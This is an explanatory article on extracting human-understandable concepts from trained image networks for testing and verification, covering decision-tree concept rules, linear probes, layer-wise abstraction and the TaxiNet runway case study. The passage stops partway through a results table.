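# Concept-guided neural network engineering: extracting human-understandable concepts from trained networks

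## What is concept-guided engineering, and what problem does it address?

Concept-guided engineering is a way of testing, debugging, verifying and monitoring neural networks in terms of properties that people can name, such as "centre-line present" or "wheels". Researchers call these properties concepts. An engineer takes a trained network, finds which of its internal values are associated with a concept, and then uses that concept to examine the network. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the approach as a programme for software engineers, using the word "feature" for a concept. One of its two test cases is TaxiNet, a network that takes a camera image of a runway and estimates the distance of the aircraft's nose from the centre-line and the aircraft's angle to it.

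### Neurons, layers and latent space

A classifier of handwritten digits is small enough to illustrate the parts of a neural network. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study with the same main title as the original, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) used one to repeat the 2023 experiments on new data. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 digits. The 784 pixel values pass through ten layers. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The result is the neuron's activation for that image. The network outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score is its answer. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network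 on labelled digits, 60,000 in this case, and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the right digit scores higher.

For a single image, the activations of all the neurons in one layer form a list of numbers, such as 0.34, −1.23, 0.17. If the layer had three neurons, the list would give a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and with a hundred neurons it gives a point in a hundred-dimensional space. That space is the layer's latent space, and the image's point in it is the image's embedding. The hope behind concept-guided engineering is that images that share a concept occupy a recognisable region of the latent space.

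An engineer can also cut the network in two at the chosen layer. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, treat a classifier f as a composition of two functions:

f(x) = head(encoder(x))

The encoder turns the input x into an embedding, and the head turns the embedding into scores. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) worked with ResNet18, a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including truck, car, deer and frog. If the network is split just before its final layer, the embedding is 512 numbers, and the head is a single linear layer that computes ten weighted sums of them. The engineer chooses where to split the network, and Hu and colleagues also considered a different split.

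### Where ordinary software engineering stalls

In conventional aviation software, engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and measure how much of that code their tests have exercised. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe why this process works poorly for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements, and people can't interpret its weights, so there is little to trace a requirement to. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree and a single test image can therefore yield 100%. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the same problem. The agency's conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every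 aspect of the design, but a learned system has no such designer.

Another problem, which concept-guided engineering addresses directly, is a mismatch of vocabulary. People write requirements about runways and pedestrians, but the program computes with pixels and weights. For example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) translates a requirement that the vehicle's system identify pedestrians into a requirement on the boxes the model draws around them. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. An engineer can check this by measurement, but only if someone has already marked the pedestrian in the image. In a new image, nothing in the pixel values defines "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats this as a problem of specification languages.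 A logical formula needs symbols that refer to things, and an array of pixels provides none.

In the TaxiNet example, the condition is fairly clearly the harder half of the requirement to write. The domain experts easily stated that a correct output is at most 1.0 metre and 5 degrees away from the ideal values. A pilot understands "whenever the centre-line is visible", but nobody knows how to write it as a formula over pixels. Listing the acceptable images wouldn't work either, because there are too many possible images. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, mention a medical data set whose colour images are only 50 by 50 pixels. With 256 possible values for each of three colours in every pixel, that size allows 256 to the power of 7,500 different images, a number about 18,000 digits long.

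### From a list of concepts to a checked network

Gopinath and colleagues proposed looking in the network's activations for concepts that have no formula. If the activations already separate runways with a centre-line from those without one, an engineer can use them in place of a formula for that concept.

People first have to agree on the concepts. Candidates may come from a simulator's settings, if a simulator produced the images, or from the system's requirements in ordinary language. The list for TaxiNet had ten concepts: centre-line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, junctions and objects on the runway. Each had its own values of interest. Skid marks, for example, could be dark, light or absent. Gopinath and colleagues call this step challenging and report that it takes several rounds with the experts. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty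 for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) shows why, with the range of concepts it calls for in pedestrian detection. These include the pedestrian's pose, movement and activity, and everything in the operational design domain (the conditions for which the makers intend the system) that may affect perception, such as lighting, occlusion, clothing and crowd density.

Later studies often saved effort by using labels that a data set already had. Hu and colleagues took 18 annotated attributes and listed which ones are relevant to each class. The list for a truck is "wheels", "text", "metallic", "rectangular", "long" and "tall", while the list for a frog is only "wet". Everything on the car's list ("wheels", "metallic", "rectangular") is also on the truck's, so with these concepts an engineer can tell a car from a truck only by what the car lacks. In their digit experiments, Formica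 and colleagues defined "line" as any image of a 1, 4 or 7, and "circle" as any image of a 0, 6, 8 or 9. This requires no extra labelling, but a link found for "line" may then reflect only those three digits and not involve straight strokes at all.

Once the concepts are chosen, someone labels a data set, which can be small. The TaxiNet team annotated 450 images by hand and held out half of them for checking. In their other case, an object detector for street scenes, the images came with labels such as "vehicle parked". The data set must include examples where a concept is present and examples where it is absent. All the annotated runway images showed cloudy daylight, so the team could not use them to extract concepts for weather or time of day.

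The engineer then runs the labelled images through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer and looks for a pattern that separates images with the concept from images without it. In the 2023 method, a decision-tree learner finds this pattern as a concept rule, which says that the concept is present (or absent) if the activations of certain neurons fall within given ranges. Mangal and colleagues replaced the concept labels with a vision-language model, which is trained on captioned images and can score how well a photograph matches a phrase.

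A program can evaluate a concept rule on any input, which makes the rule useful for engineering. Developers can run it over a large unlabelled collection to count the images that show a shadow, for example, and retrieve more of them if there are too few. They can also use it to sort the network's mistakes by concept, so they know what kind of image to add before they retrain.

For verification, the engineer takes a requirement such as "if the centre-line is present, the estimate is accurate to within a metre" and replaces the condition with the activation ranges from the rule. The resulting requirement refers only to activations and outputs, so an automatic prover can work on it. A requirement can also start from the output and constrain the concepts. For example, Mangal and colleagues require that whenever a network predicts "truck", wheels should score higher than ears, to check that the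 prediction is based on relevant concepts. In operation, the rule from the runway example can also be used to reject images that fall outside the operational design domain.

### Heatmaps and concept bottlenecks

One technique easily mistaken for concept-guided engineering is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels of a single image according to how much they matter for the output. Many heatmap methods compute how fast the score of a class changes as the value of each pixel changes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) show the limits of this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using two pictures of cats. If the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other, it is unclear how important ears are for the class "cat". Somebody would have to go through the pictures one by one to find out, since users can't query the method about ears directly.

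Heatmaps also don't show which feature of the highlighted region mattered. In bird identification, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), they usually highlight the head or upper body regardless of species, and a reader can only guess whether the network relied on colour, texture or shape. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could use heatmaps to tell which of two concepts a network relied on more, in a setting where the researchers knew the answer. Participants picked the right concept 52% of the time, which is about chance.

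A concept read from activations identifies what the network detected, not just where in the image, and the same rule applies to every image. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make this shift from location to content the main motive for working with concepts. Concepts also combine well with heatmaps. Gopinath and colleagues drew heatmaps for the neurons in their rules, and for "centre-line present" the highlighted pixels lay on the centre-line. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) produce heatmaps that show both where each concept appears in an image and how it contributes to the prediction.

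A concept bottleneck model differs from both because its designers build the concepts in during training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input and f computes the answer from those predictions alone. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a training penalty when a neuron's output doesn't match its concept's label. One of their models grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical variables that radiologists also use, including bone spurs. If the model wrongly reports a bone spur, the radiologist can correct that value and the model recalculates the grade.

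This control requires concept labels for the training data and, more importantly, influence over how the network is trained. Accuracy need not suffer much. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale), while on 200 bird species the best of them misclassified 19.9% of the photographs against 17.5%. They also predicted the bird attributes with about a third of the errors that a linear classifier made when reading them from an ordinary network's activations. But an engineer who receives a finished network, as the TaxiNet team did from its industry partner, cannot train it differently. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes more recent methods that convert a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck with a small annotated data set. Those methods still change the network,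 whereas reading a concept leaves it unchanged.

### Two assumptions

A bottleneck model is built to compute its answer from the named concepts. An engineer working with an ordinary network has to assume two things that nobody designed the training to ensure.

The activations at the chosen layer must encode the concept, meaning that the linking method can detect a difference between activations for images with the concept and those for images without it. Gopinath and colleagues concede that a network may not have learned a concept that matters to its engineers. The later layers must also use the concept, so that the output depends on it. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) relay a warning that a classifier fitted to a network's activations may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use in its own computation. The 2023 proposal bases both assumptions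 on the common view that early layers extract the important properties of the input and the dense layers near the output use those properties to make the decision.

Not every engineering use depends on both assumptions. Collecting more images with shadows, or rejecting a runway image without a centre-line, requires only that the activations reveal the concept. An explanation also requires that the head use the concept. "The estimate was wrong because of the shadow" is false if the head makes no use of the shadow, even if a rule detects it reliably.

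## Do early layers extract concepts and later layers decide?

Gopinath and colleagues cite a single essay for the view that early layers extract concepts and dense layers near the output decide, and they don't test this view themselves. In a dense layer, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In the convolutional layers that usually come earlier in an image network, each neuron receives only a small patch of the layer's input, and the same weights apply at every position.

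The view that early layers extract concepts and later layers decide combines three independent claims. The first is that concepts grow more abstract with depth, from colours and edges to wheels and faces. The second is that the right answer becomes easier to read out from deeper layers. The third, which matters most for explaining or verifying a network, is that the last layers compute the output from concepts that earlier layers have already extracted. The quality of the evidence differs considerably between the claims, and most of the evidence dates from 2014 to 2023.

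### What the cited essay shows

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies individual neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It argues that networks consist of understandable features, defined as directions in a layer's latent space, often single neurons. Early layers have detectors for edges and curves, and later layers have detectors for floppy ears and wheels. This supports the claim that features become more abstract in later layers, although the essay calls its own claims speculative and reports that researchers disagreed about whether such features were real.

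Most of the essay is about how the network builds one feature from others. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, neurons in an early layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their weights from simpler curve detectors are positive along the arc, so each neuron responds when short tangent pieces line the whole arc. Neurons for circles and spirals take these curve detectors as input. Another circuit spans four layers and detects dog heads. Its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. In a third circuit, a neuron somewhat past the middle of the network responds to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

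The essay by Olah and colleagues is weak evidence for a split between layers that extract concepts and layers that decide. It reports circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR over high-level features, but it doesn't identify a layer where extraction stops and decision starts. "Wheels below and windows above" is already logic over concepts, which Gopinath and colleagues assign to the dense layers. If anything, the circuits suggest that small decisions happen throughout the network.

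In the car circuit, the layer after the car detector has no equally pure car neuron. The network spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement the essay calls superposition. An engineer looking for a rule on single neurons might therefore find "car" easily at one layer and struggle at the next, even though the network still carries the information.

### Any network can be cut in two

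The formula f(x) = head(encoder(x)) may look like evidence for a division of labour, but it is only a way of placing brackets. A network with L layers computes

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

For any k below L, an engineer can call the first k layers the encoder and the rest the head. TaxiNet has 24 layers, so there are 23 places to cut, and the formula holds at each. It would also hold for an untrained network with random weights. It requires only that everything the later layers need passes through the cut.

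Random layers can even make quite good encoders. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear probe at each stage of a small digit classifier. A linear probe is a separate classifier that computes one weighted sum of the layer's activations per class, and training it doesn't change the network. Before the network was trained, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along its random layers. So being able to read a concept from an encoder's output doesn't show that training put it there, let alone that the head uses it.

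### Concepts do grow more abstract with depth

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the trend directly. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials, 234 object parts, 584 objects and 468 scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations over the image. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and compared the regions above the threshold with the regions where each concept appears:

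IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

with both areas summed over the whole collection. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. That is a lenient bar, since it allows the shared area to be as little as a twenty-fifth of the combined area, though they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

The main test case was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while object and part detectors became more common in the fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the same work, gives counts based on people's own descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The table leaves out the less frequent categories (materials, parts and scenes).

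| Convolutional layer | Units people could interpret | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

Object detectors increase from 4% of the interpretable units in the first layer to 59% in the fifth. The change is gradual. Object detectors are already the largest group in the third layer, and a few colour detectors remain in the fifth.

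The trend also appears in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and updates a list of numbers for each patch at each layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 conference paper, Kim, Kim and colleagues studied three such models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. They labelled 200 units per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, and found the same progression from colours and lines to objects. In the first layer, one unit responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner sat squarely within a patch. Five layers later, another responded to the foreheads of various animals.

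However, more abstract units aren't always easier to name. In the same study, people found middle-layer units harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some middle-layer units responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Kim and colleagues note that others have observed something similar in language models. An engineer who starts from a list of requirements is unlikely to include the space between two objects.

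I consider the growth in abstraction well established for image classifiers, but the concepts depend on what the network had to learn. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that was trained to colourise images and so received only colourless ones as input. Their method also covers only convolutional layers, so it gives no information about the dense layers, where the decision is supposed to happen.

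They also found that it matters a great deal which axes one reads. Suppose we rotate the whole latent space of a layer by a random rotation Q and give the head the reverse rotation as its first step:

new head(r) = head(Qᵀr)

The new network gives the same output as the original for every input. But when the researchers applied random rotations to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation would barely affect a linear probe, because the probe can learn weights that compensate. But it could easily make a concept rule useless, because the rule sets bounds on individual neurons. Whether a layer "has" a concept therefore depends partly on the method used to look for it.

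### The answer becomes easier to read out, up to a point

There is something odd about the idea that later layers contain more than earlier ones. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can't add information about the input. For a chain X → Y → Z, information theory gives

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Everything a network will ever know about a lion in a photograph is already in the pixels. What the layers can change is the form of that information, and a linear probe measures how convenient the form is.

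Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of its answers wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the last. It rose only once from one block to the next, by one percentage point. This steady decline is striking because training directly optimizes class separability only at the final layer, so the separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

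These figures show no obvious break. The largest single improvement is ten percentage points, late in the network, and the error is still falling at the end. If extraction finished at some block and decision began, I would expect the curve to show it. One limitation is that the probes received each channel's average over the image, which discards location and may put early layers at a disadvantage. The probes also predicted the network's own classes, so they measured how readable the answer was, and a concept such as "shadow" could behave differently.

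Other networks do show a break between earlier and later layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the layer where linear probes first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. This was layer 4 of 13 in a network with only dense layers, layer 7 of 19 in a convolutional network called VGG, and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

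The number of classes may explain the apparent contradiction between this result and the steady improvement in ResNet-50. With 100 classes instead of ten, the 34-layer ResNet reached the 95% mark at layer 29 instead of layer 20. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a 50-layer network may have no layers left over for a tunnel. Adding layers to the dense network, by contrast, lengthened only the tunnel, and the extractor still ended at about the fourth layer.

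I don't think the extractor and the tunnel match the division that Gopinath and colleagues have in mind. A linear classifier can already recover most of the answer at the start of the tunnel, so much of the deciding has happened by then. And in the all-dense network, dense layers did the extracting, so an engineer can't tell which job a layer does from its type.

The tunnel mostly compresses activations. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the independent directions in which activations vary noticeably, and in the dense network and VGG this number fell to roughly the number of classes. Activations for images of the same class move closer together. To test what information this compression removes, the researchers trained probes to recognise ten unfamiliar classes from the activations of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the probes worked best on the last layer before the tunnel.

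The tunnel experiments are a warning for concept-guided engineering, although none of them probed for concepts. A centre-line tracker such as TaxiNet needs little information about the weather in a runway photograph, so that information may fade in the last layers while remaining readable in earlier ones. However, the result may not apply to TaxiNet, which estimates two continuous quantities, because the experiments covered only classification.

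The tunnel's trained weights still matter, because accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers reset them to their values before training. A layer can be necessary even if it adds almost nothing to what a probe can read, because later layers depend on the form in which it passes the information on.

### What the last layers do with what they receive

Probes don't show whether a network's later layers use concepts that the early layers have already extracted. One way to test this is to keep the early layers, replace the later ones and see what is lost.

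In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the classes in B. If the frozen layers provide general-purpose concepts, the hybrid should do as well as a network trained on B from the start, which was 62.5% accurate.

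Performance held up with one or two copied layers, dropped slightly with three, and dropped more clearly with four to seven. As a control, the researchers froze the first n layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B, so that the task stayed the same. Accuracy still fell when the split came in the middle of the network, particularly after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers from scratch could not recover an equally good solution. This problem almost disappeared when the split came after layer 6 or 7, where the remaining loss in the network with layers copied from A came mainly from features specific to the classes in A.

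Neither result fits a clean split between early layers that extract concepts and later layers that decide. A middle layer is closely tied to the layers after it, so it doesn't produce concepts independently of them. The features in layers 6 and 7 are still becoming more specific to the task, which wouldn't happen if those layers only combined finished concepts.

The result for the middle layers may not hold in general. In the extended Network Dissection work, researchers froze all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and retrained the three dense layers from scratch on the same scene-recognition task. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9%, or to 51.7% when they randomly rotated the frozen layers' output before retraining. They split the network close to where Yosinski and colleagues saw a marked loss. The two groups used different images and training runs, and I know of no experiment that shows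 which difference matters.

The best evidence that the end of a network weights information extracted earlier comes from classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images (3,498 and 1,057 images in the two matching combinations, 184 and 56 in the two mismatched ones), so a network can do well in training by relying mainly on the background.

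The researchers reported accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a network handled worst. A network with this training scored 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. In a more extreme version, where every training image had a matching background, worst-case accuracy was 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background could still change its classification.

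A harder test used images with a simple picture in the top half and a more complex one in the bottom half, such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. The bottom half determined the right answer, but in the most extreme training set the top half also predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on that set got 0% on the worst combination of top and bottom. A linear classifier trained on the activations of their last convolutional layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it contained digits or clothing. The exception was the hardest pairing, digits above photographs of cars and trucks, when the top half was a perfect cue.

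Their remedy follows from this. They keep the whole encoder and retrain only the final linear layer, on a small data set in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matches or beats the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks for misleading cues. On large ImageNet models, it took minutes on a single graphics processor to reduce reliance on background and texture. They also found that the class scores on Waterbirds are roughly additive:

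score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

One would expect this behavior if the last layer received separate evidence about the bird and the background and added it up with the wrong weights.

So in some cases the last layer does decide between things that the encoder already represents. This support is limited, because the linear classifier recovers essentially the answer to the task, "waterbird" or "landbird", rather than components such as "webbed feet" from which the head would have to infer it. The experiment also doesn't show how the 49 layers below the last one divide the work. The result is reasonably consistent with the tunnel, since the final layers keep the distinctions that the task needs, and last-layer retraining uses exactly those distinctions.

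### Connections that bypass layers

The picture of a sequence of stages becomes harder to defend in networks where information can go around a layer. A ResNet block computes

x → x + r(x)

so its input x passes through unchanged and the block adds a correction r(x). If an engineer finds "wheels" in the activations after the tenth block, it may be that an earlier block detected them and the later ones simply left them alone. Reading a concept at a layer shows that it has been computed by then, and little about where.

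As an extreme case, Alain and Bengio trained a network of 128 dense layers to recognise digits, with a connection that bypassed the first 64. The network learned the task, but their probes found no useful signal passing through the bypassed layers. Early layers therefore do not necessarily extract concepts.

Bypasses also restrict where an engineer can split the network. Between two ResNet blocks, a single list of activations contains everything the later layers need. Inside a block, the head needs both the partly computed correction and x, which the bypass carries around the block's layers. If the embedding contains only one of them, the head can't reproduce the network's output.

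Vision transformers have the same structure throughout. Each module reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Kim and colleagues traced how features in this stream influence later features and finally the score of a class. They started at the last layer and picked the features that mattered most for the class, then picked the features in the previous layer that mattered most for those, and so on back to the beginning. The selected features form a circuit. To test a circuit, they replaced every feature outside it with its median value and measured how much of the class score remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, 94.1% of the score remained for a standard vision transformer, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. For two other models, DINOv2 and CLIP, the circuits kept 85.1% and 82.3%.

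These circuits run through every layer because the procedure picks features from every layer, so their span doesn't show that the decision is spread over the network's whole depth. Better evidence comes from disabling a circuit's features in one layer, which reduced the activations of its features in later layers by 54.5% on average in the standard model. Later features are built from earlier ones step by step, much as Olah and colleagues described for a convolutional network. In this account, there is no layer at which concepts are complete and reasoning begins.

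The sentence in the 2023 proposal is a fair rule of thumb for the two ends of an image classifier. The first layers detect edges and colours, and the last layer weighs the evidence. The layers in between detect and combine features at the same time, so an engineer can't assume that splitting the network at a given layer separates concepts from decisions.

### Choosing a layer

Theory doesn't determine which layer to use, so it is sensible to try several. For TaxiNet, Gopinath and colleagues used the three dense layers before the output, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. For their street-scene detector, they used layer 28 of 37 and did not explain the choice.

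Trying several layers takes little extra time if the engineer stores the activations, because the slow step, running the images through the network, then happens only once. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second through the network, compared with 6,000 per second when they read stored activations from disk. The engineer can then fit a rule or a probe for each concept at each candidate layer and compare them on held-out images. I would add an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, because random layers did so well on digits. If a concept is just as readable there, training doesn't explain why it is readable.

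Good accuracy in a single run isn't enough. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, worked with concept directions, vectors in latent space along which one can measure a concept's strength. They repeated the training of each direction several times from different starting conditions and scored each layer by

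stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when the directions are used to distinguish each concept from all the others. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the directions from different runs, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Stability is the product of the two, so a layer with a separability of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5 scores 0.45, and a layer with 0.8 for both is a better choice because it scores 0.64. The first layer's low consistency suggests that several different directions separate the labelled images about equally well, which leaves the engineer little reason to trust any one of them as the concept.

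Very wide layers make this problem worse. Layer 28 of the street-scene detector has 798,720 neurons, and Gopinath and colleagues had 2,000 images to learn from, or about 400 neurons per image. Among so many neurons, some will separate the images by chance. Alain and Bengio dealt with wide layers by averaging each channel over the image or keeping a random subset of neurons. Mikriukov and colleagues found that this sort of aggregation can also make concept directions more stable. However, averaging loses position, so it would work poorly for a concept such as "aircraft left of the centre-line".

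The best layer can differ between concepts, and the kind of concept gives some idea of where to start looking. Colours and textures, such as dark skid marks, may be easiest to find in early or middle layers, and whole objects in later ones. For a property that the output doesn't depend on, such as the weather, it makes sense to include layers well before the end, in case the final ones have discarded it.

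The best layer also depends on the purpose. If the concept is only needed to retrieve images or reject unsuitable ones, the most accurate and stable layer is best, at any depth. For an explanation or a proof about the output, a late layer has an advantage because less of the network lies between the concept and the result. If only a linear layer remains, the engineer can calculate exactly how much a step along a concept direction changes each score. This helps little if the concept is hard to read at that layer, and even if it is easy to read, the engineer still has to test separately whether the head uses it.

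## How are rules for a concept read off neuron activations?

After an engineer chooses a layer, feature-guided analysis (FGA) uses a decision tree to look for concept rules in the layer's activations. The tree classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about the activation of one neuron. Researchers first used decision trees this way to predict a network's output, and later to find concepts.

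### Prophecy and patterns of active neurons

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for conditions inside a network that guarantee a property of its output, such as a particular answer. Their method, Prophecy, works with neurons that replace negative sums with zero, and records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off (zero).

Their smallest example is a network with two inputs and two possible answers. The two neurons in its first hidden layer compute

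A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Five inputs then give these activations:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | Does the network answer "class 1"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | no |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | no |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | yes |

The tree learner finds that the network outputs class 1 whenever A is on and B is off. This pattern is pure and has a support of two, meaning two of the inputs match it. Inputs with both neurons on get different outputs, so the method drops that pattern. In this tiny network, the later weights guarantee that every possible input matching the pure pattern gives class 1. In general, a pattern from a tree is only a candidate until someone checks it.

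The dropped pattern shows that recording only whether neurons are on or off can lose useful information. B is 1 for the input in class 1 and 7 for the other, so a bound such as B ≤ 4 would tell them apart. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a newer version of the tool that can learn such bounds. It describes FGA as an application of the tool in which a concept replaces the output property. *Case Study*, an analysis of centre-line tracking, had already applied the tool to an industry partner's runway network, so extending it to concepts in TaxiNet was a small step.

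A prover can check a rule about the network's output for every possible input, because the network computes both the activations and the output. But nothing in the network defines a concept such as "shadow", so engineers can only measure how often a rule for shadows agrees with people's labels.

### From labelled images to a rule

FGA fits a separate tree for each concept, using the activations that the labelled images produce at the chosen layer. The tree learner searches for the neuron and threshold that best separate images with the concept from images without it, splits the images at that threshold, and repeats the search within each group.

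Formica and colleagues illustrate the result with a small tree. The first question is whether neuron 15 of a layer is at most 0.68. If it is, the next question is whether neuron 9 is at most 0.34. The images that pass both tests end up in a leaf with 212 images that have the concept and none that lack it, so the path to that leaf becomes a rule:

N₁₅ ≤ 0.68 and N₉ ≤ 0.34 ⇒ concept present

Another leaf in the same tree contains 66 images with the concept and three without it. FGA discards this leaf, although 96% of its images have the concept, because it keeps only pure rules. In general, a rule has the form

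L_j ≤ N_j(x) ≤ U_j for every neuron j in the layer ⇒ concept present (or absent)

where N_j(x) is the activation of neuron j for input x, and L_j and U_j are its lower and upper bounds. A neuron that the path never tests has no bounds. The region that satisfies such a rule is a box in latent space with sides parallel to the axes.

A path can test the same neuron more than once, so the number of clauses can overstate how complicated a rule is. One of the rules for the digit 1 has 15 clauses, although its layer has only ten neurons. It requires one neuron to exceed 4.34 and later to exceed 5.34, which makes the earlier clause redundant.

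A tree usually yields several pure rules for a concept. They all have 100% precision on the images they were derived from, so FGA picks the rule with the highest recall on those images. The chosen rule is then tested on held-out images.

An image that doesn't match the rule for "shadow present" may still show a shadow. An engineer needs a separate rule for "shadow absent" to conclude that there is none, and some images will match neither rule. But a probe gives an answer for every image.

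In their 2026 work on ensembles, Formica and colleagues show how precision and recall differ using a made-up test set of 7,203 images, 4,000 of which have the concept. The last row of the table combines two rules, so an image matches if it satisfies either one.

| Rule | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,900 | 31 | 2,900 / 2,931 = 98.9% | 2,900 / 4,000 = 72.5% |
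| Second | 1,100 | 221 | 1,100 / 1,321 = 83.3% | 1,100 / 4,000 = 27.5% |
| Either | 4,000 | 252 | 4,000 / 4,252 = 94.1% | 4,000 / 4,000 = 100% |

FGA alone would keep the first rule and miss more than a quarter of the images that contain the concept. Joining the rules finds all of these images but produces about eight times as many false positives.

### Runways and street scenes

The TaxiNet team searched the three dense layers for a rule for each value of each concept, using half of its 450 annotated images, and tested the rules on the other half. The replication study by Formica and colleagues reprints the results:

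| Concept | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-line present | 92.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 4 |
| Centre-line absent | 40.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 2 |
| Shadow present | 86.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% | 3 |
| Shadow absent | 94.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 3 |
| Dark skid marks | 52.5% | 94.4% | 43.5% | 2 |
| Light skid marks | 97.8% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 4 |
| No skid marks | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
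| Position left | 91.0% | 100.0% | 75.2% | 3 |
| Position right | 90.0% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 3 |
| Position on | 45.0% | 13.5% | 45.5% | 6 |
| Heading towards | 83.0% | 73.9% | 16.5% | 7 |
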